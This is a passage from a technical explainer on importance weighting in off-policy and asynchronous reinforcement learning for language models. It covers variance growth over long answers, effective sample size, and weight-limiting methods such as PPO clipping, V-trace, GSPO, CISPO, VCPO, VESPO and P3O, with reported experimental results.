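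Suppose now that the divergence is $c$ at every prefix. Hold the first $T-1$ tokens fixed and average over the last one. Whatever the prefix was, the squared ratio of the last token averages $1+c$, so this factor comes out of the expression:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_1^2\cdots\rho_T^2]=(1+c)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_1^2\cdots\rho_{T-1}^2]$$

Repeating the step for every earlier token gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2]=(1+c)^T,\qquad \mathrm{Var}_\mu(W)=(1+c)^T-1$$

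If the divergence varies from prefix to prefix, replacing $c$ with the largest divergence gives an upper limit on the mean squared weight, which is how Li and Liu state the result. With the two-action divergence of 0.36, the mean squared weight reaches about 22 after ten tokens. Real policies are much closer to each other. A divergence of 0.001 means that a typical ratio lies within about 3% of 1. The mean squared weight is then 2.7 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for one of 10,000.

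Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, trace the difficulty to the importance weight being a product over tokens, while the gradient of a rollout's log-probability is a sum over them. The gradient grows at most in proportion to the rollout's length, but the variance of the weight that multiplies it grows exponentially. Averaging over a larger batch reduces the variance only in proportion to the batch size. Keeping the noise from the weights constant while answers grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens would therefore require a batch about 8,000 times as large.

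The effective sample size expresses this as a number of rollouts. For $N$ rollouts with weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is $N$ when all the weights are equal, but only about 1.2 for four rollouts with weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. As the batch grows, the effective share of the rollouts approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2]$, because the average weight is 1. For $c=0.001$, this share is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. By this measure, 1,024 rollouts of 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about a twentieth of one on-policy rollout.

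When two policies are close, the chi-squared divergence is roughly twice the KL divergence. The median of 0.00022 nats per token in the Beam run would correspond to a $c$ of about 0.00044. At 10,000 tokens, that gives a mean squared weight of about 80 and an effective share of 1.2%. This rough conversion assumes that the differences between the policies are small and spread evenly over the answer. A few tokens to which $\pi$ gives far more probability than $\mu$ could make the mean squared weight much larger.

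### Many tiny weights and a few huge ones

The average weight stays at 1 as the variance grows, so a few huge weights must offset many tiny ones. The logarithm of $W$ is the sum of $T$ small terms. If these terms are only weakly dependent, their sum over a long answer is approximately normal, so the weight is approximately log-normal. Since the weight has mean 1 and mean square $e^{\sigma^2}$, $\log W$ then has variance $\sigma^2$ and mean $-\sigma^2/2$, and the median weight is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$. For $c=0.001$, $\sigma^2$ is about one thousandth of the answer's length.

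| Tokens in the answer | Mean squared weight | Effective share of the batch | Median weight | Share of rollouts that carries half the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 90% | 0.95 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 37% | 0.61 | 16% |
| 4,000 | 54 | 1.8% | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 0.005% | 0.007 | 0.08% |

At 10,000 tokens, only about 6% of the weights exceed 1. Half of the total weight comes from rollouts with weights above 148. The current policy would produce such rollouts half the time, but the old policy produces them only about once in 1,300 attempts. The batch therefore contains almost no rollouts that are typical of the current policy.

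In about 45% of batches of 1,024 rollouts, no weight exceeds 148, and the weights average about 0.5, so the update tends to be too small. About one batch in a hundred contains a rollout with a weight above 5,000. That single rollout adds about five times as much weight as the whole batch should have, so the update sharply raises or lowers the probability of that one text. These errors would cancel over an unlimited number of batches if the two policies stayed fixed. In training, however, one oversized update changes the policy before other batches can offset it.

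Most trainers rescale any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit. This prevents very large steps, but a single rollout with a huge weight still sets the direction of the update. Rescaling also brings back some bias, because the rare large updates no longer make up for the many small ones. Developers therefore usually limit the weights themselves, which introduces a different bias.

### When the effective sample size misleads

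The sample formula uses only the weights in the batch, so it cannot account for large weights that the batch lacks. It also never falls below 1, even when the true value is 0.05 rollouts. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version based on KL divergence, which also never falls below 1.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a simple example of this failure. A sampler picks uniformly among $N$ outcomes. Under the target distribution, one outcome has slightly more than half of the probability and the others share the rest equally. With a million outcomes, the likely one has a weight of about 500,000 and each of the others has a weight of about 0.5. A batch of 1,000 samples misses the likely outcome 99.9% of the time. All the weights in the batch are then equal, so the effective sample size computed from them is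 1,000, the maximum, even though the batch misses half of the target distribution.

The average weight would reveal this, since it is 0.5 instead of 1. *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a documentation page for the open-source training framework Swift, lists the average weight among the logged metrics, with an ideal value of 1. A low average could be due to either a missed large weight or a sampling cut-off, and either one is a reason to distrust the effective sample size.

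Swift's chi-squared metric for whole answers can also mislead, for a different reason. It replaces the product of the ratios with their geometric mean, $W^{1/T}$, to stay on the same scale as the metric for single tokens. In the log-normal example at 10,000 tokens, rollouts with weights of 148 and 0.007 have geometric means of 1.0005 and 0.9995. The metric would come out at about −0.001, even though a true chi-squared divergence can't be negative and the variance of the actual weights is about 22,000.

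### How many rollouts would be enough

A batch size calculated from the variance can be larger than necessary. In the example with 10,000 tokens, more than half of the mean squared weight comes from fewer than one rollout in a billion. Practically no batch will contain one of these rollouts, so their contribution to the variance is a poor measure of the error in a typical batch.

Chatterjee and Diaconis found a more accurate threshold. Under fairly general conditions, the number of samples needed is about

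$$n\approx e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu)}$$

The divergence $L$ in the theorem is between distributions over whole answers. It equals the sum of the average divergences at each token along answers sampled from $\pi$. Let $s$ be the typical fluctuation of $\log W$ among these answers. A sample of size $e^{L+O(s)}$ is enough to accurately estimate any quantity whose mean square under $\pi$ is not too large. With only $e^{L-O(s)}$ samples, even the average weight, which should be 1, will probably be well below 1.

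In the log-normal example, the divergence $L$ at 10,000 tokens is about 5 nats, so the threshold is $e^5$, or roughly 150 rollouts. The threshold is only approximate at that length, because $s$ is about 3.2, which gives a range from about 6 to 3,500 rollouts. As answers get longer, the spread $s$ shrinks relative to $L$, since $L$ grows in proportion to the length and $s$ only with its square root. At 100,000 tokens, $L$ is 50 and $s$ is 10, so even the lower end of the range is $e^{40}$, or more than $10^{17}$ rollouts.

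The sample count based on KL divergence never exceeds the mean squared weight, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. In one example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, each sample is 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target distribution is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas call for about 3,700 samples based on the KL divergence and 2.8 million based on the variance. They also simulated this case with up to a million samples and estimated the error from the sampled weights, as practitioners commonly do. The estimated error stayed fairly small throughout, even at sample sizes where the true error was large.

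As a better check, they suggest measuring the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated batches. If that share is still large, the batch is too small. A small share usually suggests that the batch is large enough, but the check fails in their example with one special outcome, for the same reason that the effective sample size does.

Training can make progress even when a batch is below the theorem's threshold. The theorem concerns a single accurate estimate, whereas each training step needs only a gradient that is roughly right on average, because small steps average out much of the noise. But the threshold grows exponentially, so once answers are long and the policies have drifted apart, adding rollouts cannot make the full weight usable.

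### Training on very old solutions

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, tested importance weighting on data much further from the current policy than an ordinary asynchronous system would use. They chose 1,000 maths problems that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Before reinforcement learning began, they sampled from the model until it had solved each problem once, and stored those solutions. During training, the model made eight fresh attempts at a problem. If all eight failed, their advantages were zero and the model learned nothing from them, so the trainer added the stored solution to the batch with importance weights.

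Setlur and colleagues weighted each token separately and capped the weights instead of using the full rollout weight, which they said had "prohibitive variance". They also scaled each stored solution down by the number of attempts it took to find, because a solution kept for being correct is not an ordinary sample from the old model.

Even with these precautions, the gradients varied much more from step to step than in on-policy training. The size of the average gradient stayed close to the on-policy level for a while and then spiked. In these runs, the training reward collapsed during the spike, even though the trainer scaled any gradient larger than 1 down to 1.

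The cause is less clear. The token weights were often tiny, around 0.001, so an exploding product $W$ was not to blame. Setlur and colleagues blame both the noise from the weights and the bias from capping them, and suggest that repeatedly training the model towards very unlikely text led it to memorise the stored solutions. They considered the full weight too noisy to try, which is the clearest evidence against using it.

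Using the stored solutions as starting points worked better. The model received the first part of a stored solution, continued it, and learned only from its own continuation. The average gradient was larger and less noisy than with either of the other methods. Part of that improvement came from generating fewer tokens, so the comparison does not show how much importance weighting alone hurts training.

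### Large ratios after tool calls

A few tokens with large probability ratios can make the importance weights explode while the average KL divergence looks normal. Suppose that $\pi$ gives a token a probability of 1% and $\mu$ gives it 0.01%, and that the two policies agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. The KL divergence at that position is 0.036 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is 0.98 because it squares the ratio of 100. If one position in every hundred is like this and the policies agree everywhere else, the average KL divergence is 0.00036 nats per token, not far from the Beam run's median. Over 1,000 tokens, the mean squared weight is about 930. It would be about 2 if the same average KL divergence came from small differences spread evenly across all positions.

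Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that use tools. A tool's output, such as a web page or an error message, can put the model in a situation it would rarely have reached by its own writing. The paper found that the policy in the denominator of the ratio often gave low probabilities to the tokens that followed, so a modest update could change the ratio a great deal.

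To find the problem, Microsoft tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio per token, separately for text before and after tool calls. In contexts with only text, this figure stayed level or fell during training. After tool calls, it rose steadily, and the effective sample size declined. Meanwhile, the overall loss, reward, entropy and average KL divergence remained stable. When Microsoft restricted what the tools could return, the growth in large ratios largely stopped, which supports the idea that tool outputs were causing it.

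Microsoft first noticed the pattern in large production runs, but the experiments that isolate it were small and short. The company claims only the general pattern, not particular thresholds. It also calls the denominator a "reference policy" without saying whether this is the policy that sampled the data. If it is not, the measurements show how ratios can grow but not how noisy an off-policy correction would be. The 95th percentile can also miss rare, large ratios. In the example above, $\mu$ would sample the token with a ratio of 100 only once in every 10,000 visits to such a position, which is far too rare to affect that percentile.

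## Clipping, truncating and masking the weights

The full importance weight $W$ removes the bias of old data but adds variance. Some methods drop the ratios altogether and accept the bias, but most systems compromise by limiting the weights. A tighter limit means less variance and usually more bias.

For example, a rollout of four tokens might have importance ratios of 1.1, 0.7, 3.0 and 1.15. The exact correction multiplies them, which gives the whole rollout a weight of 2.66. The token-level correction weights each token by its own ratio, so the third token carries about half of the total weight. The geometric mean of the ratios, $2.66^{1/4}$, is 1.28.

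### PPO's clipped objective

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, allows several updates on one batch by removing the incentive to move far from the policy that wrote it. For each token, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. GRPO uses the same objective. When the first term is smaller, the token's gradient has weight $\rho_t$. When the clipped term is smaller, it is a constant, so the token has no gradient.

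With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. When the advantage $A$ is positive, the objective is $A\min(\rho_t,1.2)$, which stops rising once the ratio $\rho_t$ passes 1.2. When $A$ is negative, the objective is $A\max(\rho_t,0.8)$, which stops rising once $\rho_t$ falls below 0.8.

| Ratio | Weight if the advantage is positive | Weight if the advantage is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
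| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

A token loses its gradient only if the update would push its ratio further out of the range. The 0.7 token keeps its gradient when the advantage is positive, and the 3.0 token keeps its triple weight when the advantage is negative, because in both cases the update moves the token's probability back towards its old value. This rule makes sense for limiting the size of a step, but it does little to reduce variance. With a negative advantage, the 3.0 token carries 57% of the rollout's remaining weight, and a token with a ratio of 100 would get a weight of 100. The limit on movement isn't strict either, because tokens share the model's weights, so updates on other tokens can still change a clipped token's probability.

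Clipping biases the gradient by the amount the dropped tokens would have contributed. In the example, it removes 3.0 of the total token weight of 5.95 when the advantage is positive.

The dropped tokens are often rare. A token with an old probability of 0.01 reaches a ratio of 1.2 when its probability rises to 0.012, whereas a token that started at 0.9 can never reach that ratio because its probability cannot exceed 1. Upper clipping therefore limits how far training raises the probability of tokens that the old policy seldom chose, including some important ones, such as a "wait" that leads the model to recheck its work. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, which helps a little because the rare token now reaches the limit at 0.0128.

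The right clipping range also depends on the model and the software. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and three values of $\epsilon$. The model's reward over the last five steps averaged 0.196 with $\epsilon$ at 0.2, 0.467 at 0.4 and 0.514 at 0.6. Each batch received only one update, so the ratios differed from 1 only because of engine mismatch. The three settings made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran each setting only once, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

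### Truncated importance sampling

Truncated importance sampling replaces $W$ with $\min(W,c)$ for some cap $c$. What it removes from the exact average is the part of each weight above the cap, so for any quantity $f$

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(W,c)f]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{c}{W}\Big)f\Big]$$

The last term is the bias. A cap of 2 removes about a quarter of the four-token rollout's contribution, since 1 − 2/2.66 ≈ 0.25, while a cap of 8 removes none of it. The mean squared clipped weight is at most $c$, however long the answers are, because $\min(W,c)^2\le cW$ and $W$ averages 1.

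In the earlier log-normal example with 10,000-token answers, a cap of 8 reduces the mean squared weight from 22,000 to about 1.3 and raises the effective share of the batch from 0.005% to about 6%. But the average weight falls from 1 to 0.28, because the cap reduces the weights of the answers that $\pi$ favours most strongly over $\mu$. These answers reflect what the model has recently learnt.

Truncation also makes the average gradient depend on the baseline again. In the two-action example, a cap of 1 reduces A's weight from 1.6 to 1. The average gradient is then 0.07 without a baseline and 0.13 with a baseline of 1.0, instead of 0.16 in both cases.

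A trainer can also truncate each token's ratio separately. With a cap of 2, the example's tokens would have weights of 1.1, 0.7, 2.0 and 1.15. Truncation adds its own bias to the bias that token-level weighting already has.

### V-trace

V-trace, which DeepMind introduced in 2018 for agents that play games, truncates the ratios inside an estimate of future reward. It needs a critic, a second network that predicts the expected future reward $V(s)$ from each state. It corrects the critic's prediction with the errors observed later in the rollout:

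$$v_t=V(s_t)+\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\min(\bar c,\rho_{t+i})\Big)\min(\bar\rho,\rho_{t+k})\,\delta_{t+k}$$

Here $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ is the critic's error at one step, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\bar c$ and $\bar\rho$ are caps, usually both 1. In the four-token rollout, exact weighting would multiply the four errors by 1.1, 0.77, 2.31 and 2.66, while V-trace with both caps at 1 multiplies them by 1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7.

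When the per-token weights are capped at 1, their product can only shrink as the answer gets longer. For answers of 1,000 tokens with a chi-squared divergence of 0.001 per token, it falls to about 0.000003. A reward at the end of such an answer then reaches the early tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions for the prefixes in between.

Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*, explain that truncation makes the estimate converge to the value of a different policy. This policy is proportional to $\min(\bar\rho\mu,\pi)$ and lies between the old policy $\mu$ and the current policy $\pi$. If $\mu$ nearly always turns left and $\pi$ nearly always turns right, V-trace with a cap of $\bar\rho=1$ evaluates a policy that turns left half the time, however much data it has.

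The same distortion affects the policy gradient, as if each action's value were multiplied by $\min(1,\bar\rho\mu/\pi)$. This lowers the effective value of actions that have become more likely under the policy. Suppose that in the two-action example A still earns 1.5 but B earns 1.0. A's value is multiplied by 0.5/0.8, which gives 0.94, so the update favours B even though A earns more.

Mixing in fresh data corrects this. In the same example, the update points the right way once more than a ninth of the data is fresh. If the policy almost always chose A while the old data stayed the same, more than a third would have to be fresh. In experiments on 30 three-dimensional game tasks, Schmitt and colleagues found that one eighth fresh data was enough for stable learning, and that an agent trained on this mixture needed fewer interactions to learn than one trained on fresh data alone. An otherwise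 identical agent trained only on replayed data did much worse.

### Rejecting whole rollouts

Masking sets the weight to zero once $W$ exceeds a threshold $c$. The four-token rollout, which has a weight of 2.66, is dropped at a threshold of 2 and keeps its full weight at a threshold of 8. Truncation removes only the excess above the cap, while masking removes the whole weight, so the bias from masking is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]$ restricted to answers with $W>c$. In the log-normal example, masking at 8 leaves an average weight of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for truncation. However, masking keeps text with extremely large weights out of the update, which is also why developers use it against engine mismatch.

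Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, compared masking with truncation on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained on grade-school maths with rollouts up to 12 updates old. They applied thresholds of 2 and 8 to token ratios, whole-rollout weights and geometric means. Masking by whole-rollout weight discarded nearly every rollout at both thresholds, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Truncating the whole-rollout weight at 8 delayed collapse the longest, but none of the settings reliably prevented it. M2PO, which drops tokens until a measure of the spread of the remaining ratios is small enough, also became unstable in this set-up.

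Huang and colleagues deliberately made the comparison harsh by running it on a type of graphics processor known for large engine mismatch, which can cause collapse even without any lag. Their results with larger models on newer processors are better evidence about staleness.

Some rules reject only part of the data with suspicious ratios. DeepSeek-V3.2 drops a rollout only if its geometric-mean ratio passes a threshold and its advantage is negative, so rollouts with non-negative advantages stay in the batch whatever their ratios.

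### GSPO and turn-level weights

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), from the Qwen team, applies PPO's clipping to one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean $W^{1/T}$. All four tokens in the example get the same ratio of 1.28. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, they all lose their gradient if the advantage is positive, and their gradients are all multiplied by 1.28 if it is negative. The ranges used in practice are much narrower, because a geometric mean over thousands of tokens stays close to 1. Shen and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004 in their GSPO tests.

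The geometric mean has low variance but is no longer an importance weight. A 400-token answer with the same average log-ratio as the four-token one also gets 1.28, although its true weight is about $10^{42}$. Shen and colleagues show that the normalised weight corrects towards a distribution proportional to $\mu^{1-1/T}\pi^{1/T}$, which approaches $\mu$ as answers grow longer. GSPO therefore uses the old data almost uncorrected and discards rollouts whose average ratio is too far from 1.

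To test normalisation by itself, Shen and colleagues added it to their method, VESPO, which normally uses the product $W$. Training was stable with $W$, but dividing $\log W$ by $\sqrt{T}$ caused repeated gradient spikes, and dividing it by $T$ caused a collapse around step 350. They argue that normalisation lets long answers dominate the update, which makes answers even longer. Because they designed VESPO's weighting for $W$, the test is weaker evidence about methods designed for normalisation.

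*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios over each turn of a tool-using rollout. If the first two tokens of the example form one turn and the last two another, the turns have ratios of 0.88 and 1.86. With a positive advantage and a range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping keeps the first turn and drops the second, including a token whose own ratio of 1.15 is within the range.

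In a single run with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answered questions with a search tool, turn-level weighting greatly reduced the gradient explosions of ordinary PPO. The gradient norm still spiked to between 1,000 and 2,000, and performance dropped sharply at those points. Li and colleagues therefore also divide the whole gradient by the size of the contribution that clipping removed, whenever that size is larger than 1. This makes the update smaller when clipping removes a large contribution from the batch.

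GRPO with only this second rule stayed stable on a set of search questions where plain GRPO and GSPO collapsed. Turn-level weighting has weaker support, since it did not prevent the drops when used alone.

### CISPO and decoupled PPO

CISPO, which the company MiniMax introduced in 2025, caps each token's ratio and treats the result as a fixed weight on $\nabla\log\pi$. With a cap of 1.2, the four tokens get weights of 1.1, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.15, whatever the sign of the advantage. The rare token keeps its gradient when the advantage is positive and no longer dominates the update when the advantage is negative.

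The tradeoff is that CISPO doesn't limit how far a token's probability can move. If the advantage is positive, further updates on the same rollout keep raising the third token's probability even though it has already tripled. Shen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with eight updates per batch, and their CISPO run collapsed around step 280. They attribute the collapse to uncontrolled variance at the level of the whole answer, but the lack of a limit on probability changes could also explain it.

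PPO's single ratio has to limit both the step size and the influence of old data. Decoupled PPO, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman proposed in 2022, separates the two by means of a recent snapshot of the model, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. Its objective is

$$\min\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu},\,c_w\Big)\cdot\min\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}A,\;\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon\Big)A\Big)$$

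The first factor corrects for the age of the data and is held constant during differentiation. The second is PPO's objective, with the ratio measured from the snapshot instead of the old policy. Suppose the snapshot already gave the token with ratio 3.0 2.75 times its old probability. The latest updates then raised that probability by only 9%, so the token keeps its gradient, with a weight of 3.0, even if its advantage is positive. Ordinary PPO would have dropped that gradient because of changes made many updates ago.

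If the trainer takes a new snapshot before every update, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ and the clip has no effect. Fakoor and colleagues point out that the gradient then equals CISPO's with a cap of $c_w$.

Decoupled PPO needs each token's probability under $\mu$ when it was sampled. If the system did not store these probabilities, the trainer would have to recompute them with the old weights, and for an asynchronous rollout it would need every version of the weights that generated part of it. Using the snapshot's probabilities in place of $\mu$'s avoids this work, but it makes the first factor 1 for every token. This removes the correction for old data, while the clip still appears to work normally.

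Stored probabilities can also differ from the ones used for sampling. When Fakoor and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, their software recorded the probabilities before applying the temperature, so the ratios did not reflect the change. At a temperature of 0.6, both GRPO and their own method collapsed. The lower temperature also made the samples less varied, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of the wrong ratios.

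### VCPO

Fixed thresholds do not adjust to how stale a batch is. Huang and colleagues' VCPO (Variance Controlled Policy Optimization) keeps a fixed cap of 8 on the whole-rollout weight but adapts the learning rate and the baseline to each batch.

The learning rate $\eta$ depends on the effective sample size of the uncapped weights:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{ESS}/B}{r_{\text{on}}}}$$

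where $B$ is the batch size and $r_{\text{on}}$ is the value of $\mathrm{ESS}/B$ without any lag. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for the Adam optimiser, which says that a batch $k$ times as large permits a learning rate $\sqrt{k}$ times as high. Put the four-token rollout in a batch with three others whose weights are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.24. The effective sample size is 2.07 out of 4, so with $r_{\text{on}}=1$ the learning rate falls to 72% of its normal value.

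VCPO's baseline is the one that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient:

$$b=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2\,R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability. It lies close to the rewards of the rollouts that would otherwise dominate. Suppose only the rollout with weight 2.66 earned a reward of 1, the others earned 0, and all four gradients are equally large. The ordinary mean reward of 0.25 gives the heavy rollout a weighted advantage of 2.0, against −0.15 or less in size for the others. VCPO's baseline is 0.91, which reduces the heavy rollout's weighted advantage to 0.23, and the largest of the others becomes −0.55. Computing the gradient norms added 19% to the time per training step.

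Huang and colleagues compared VCPO with synchronous training on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Task | Permitted lag with VCPO | Synchronous score | VCPO score | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

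Training with truncation alone collapsed in all three settings. VCPO used 2.5 times fewer GPU hours on AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, partly because it ran for 220 steps instead of 300. Per step, it used a little over half as many GPU hours.

Two further tests suggest that the adaptation matters. On MATH-500, adding either the learning-rate rule or the new baseline to truncation made training more stable, and adding both worked best. Keeping the learning rate ten times lower throughout training also improved stability, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. VCPO remained stable with a permitted lag of 128 updates.

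The effective sample size usually fell just before collapse in the failed runs, which fits the explanation that a few rollouts had come to dominate. But VCPO can keep the learning rate high when a batch happens to contain no rollouts with large importance weights and so represents the current policy badly. Huang and colleagues tested only dense models, in which every token uses all the network's parameters. They left mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised parts of the network, to future work.

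### VESPO

VESPO (Variational Sequence-level Soft Policy Optimization), by Shen and colleagues, replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve. It starts from the observation that any function $\phi(W)$ used as a weight corrects the data towards some distribution $Q\propto\mu\,\phi(W)$. Shen and colleagues therefore choose $Q$ first. They look for the one that minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\mu)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log W]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[W]\le C$$

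The first term keeps $Q$ near the available data, the second pulls it towards answers that $\pi$ favours, and the constraint limits the variance. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero gives $\log Q=\log\mu+\alpha\log W-\lambda W$ plus a constant, where $\lambda$ enforces the constraint. The weight is therefore $W^{\alpha}e^{-\lambda W}$. After rescaling so that a rollout with $W=1$ has weight 1, it becomes

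$$\phi(W)=W^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-W)}$$

VESPO uses $(c_1,c_2)=(2,3)$ for positive advantages and $(3,2)$ for negative ones. The four-token rollout, with $W=2.66$, gets a weight of 0.05 if its advantage is positive and 0.68 if it is negative. A rollout with $W=0.5$ gets 1.12 if its advantage is positive and 0.34 if it is negative. Like PPO, VESPO suppresses an update more strongly when it would push the policies further apart. No weight can exceed about 1.24.

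The derivation determines the shape of the curve but not its constants. With $\alpha=1$ and no constraint, $Q$ would be exactly $\pi$. VESPO uses larger values, 2 and 3, which Shen and colleagues chose because they worked well. The curve also shrinks most weights sharply when they are widely spread. In the log-normal example at 10,000 tokens, the median weight of 0.007 becomes 0.001 for a positive advantage and less than 0.00001 for a negative one, so most of the batch would contribute almost nothing.

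Shen and colleagues ran their main comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They split each large batch into between 4 and 64 mini-batches, so the last update used data up to 63 updates old. The table gives the average accuracy (in per cent) on four maths benchmarks. SAPO is a method that uses smooth weights for single tokens.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
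|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 20.9 | 64.5 |
| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 16.5 | 61.8 |

With eight updates per batch, VESPO's closest competitor was BAPO, which adjusts PPO's clipping range during training and caps the weights of tokens with negative advantages. BAPO scored 63.6, while CISPO scored 48.7. VESPO's lead was much smaller on other models. It tied with SAPO at 60.9 on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and beat GRPO by 28.3 to 26.8 on a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

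Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, which inflates all the scores and hides late collapses. The competing methods ran with their published settings, and some might have scored higher if tuned for this model. Even so, VESPO lost 8.2 points between 4 and 64 updates per batch, less than GSPO and far less than SAPO. GRPO lost less, 5.4 points, but started from a much lower score.

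### A cap set by each batch

Fakoor and two co-authors designed P3O (Policy-on Policy-off Policy Optimization) in 2019 for games and simulated robots, and Fakoor and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2026. P3O replaces PPO's fixed range with $e$, the effective sample size of the batch's token ratios divided by the number of tokens. It gives each token the weight $\min(\rho_t,e)$ and adds a penalty of $(1-e)$ times the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. When all ratios are 1, $e$ is 1, the penalty vanishes and the gradient equals GRPO's. As the ratios spread out, $e$ falls, which lowers the cap and strengthens the penalty.

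If the four tokens were the whole batch, $e$ would be 0.74. The weights would be 0.74, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.74, so the token with a ratio of 3.0 would have the same weight as two of the others. The penalty's coefficient would be 0.26.

P3O never multiplies ratios together, so a longer answer does not by itself lower $e$, but the bias of token-level weighting remains. The penalty uses an estimate of the KL divergence from the sampled tokens alone, and the gradient of this estimate grows without limit as a ratio approaches zero. In the example, a token with a ratio of 0.01 would receive a push of about 26 from the penalty, far more than the cap allows for the reward term.

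P3O helped most clearly with engine mismatch rather than staleness. Fakoor and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at normal precision but generated its rollouts at lower precision, with one update per batch. GRPO and P3O reached nearly the same peak reward at step 16, but GRPO then collapsed. The model scored 22.8% on a set of competition problems (AMC) before training. At step 30, it scored 52.9% with P3O and 2.9% with GRPO.

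P3O's lead was smaller with stale data. On grade-school maths with a four-billion-parameter model and rollouts up to 10 versions old, P3O ended with a reward of 0.607, against 0.510 for GRPO with the decoupled objective. GRPO had been ahead for much of the middle of training. Each result comes from one run.

P3O also sometimes does worse than a well-chosen fixed clipping range. In the experiment with three clipping ranges, GRPO with $\epsilon=0.6$ beat P3O on all five maths benchmarks when the models could write up to 16,384 tokens. Both methods had trained on rollouts of at most 1,024 tokens, and both scored below the untrained model in this test.

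### Bounds, biases and failures

| Method | What it bounds | Bias it adds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | Each token's movement away from the old policy | Omits tokens beyond the range, often rare ones | Large ratios with negative advantages keep their full weight, and the best range varies between models |
| Truncated importance sampling | The weight of a rollout or token | Undercounts answers that the current policy strongly favours | Collapsed at lags of 10 to 12 updates in the runs by Huang and colleagues |
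| V-trace | Each ratio in the estimate of future reward | Evaluates a policy between the old one and the current one | Training only on old data, or with a poor critic |
| Masking whole rollouts | The largest weight in the batch | Omits answers beyond the threshold entirely | Can discard nearly every rollout |
| GSPO | The geometric-mean ratio of an answer | Leaves most of the bias of old data in long answers | Collapsed on search questions in the runs by Li and colleagues |
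| Turn-level weighting | The geometric-mean ratio of a turn | Ignores the ratios of other turns | Gradient spikes remained until a second rule reduced the updates |
| CISPO | Each token's weight | Token-level bias and truncation | Nothing limits how far repeated updates move a token |
| Decoupled PPO | The weight of old data and, separately, movement since the snapshot | Token-level bias, truncation and clipping | Missing or incorrect sampling probabilities |
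| VCPO | The rollout's weight and the learning rate | Truncation, which also makes the baseline affect the average gradient | The batch happens to contain none of the large weights |
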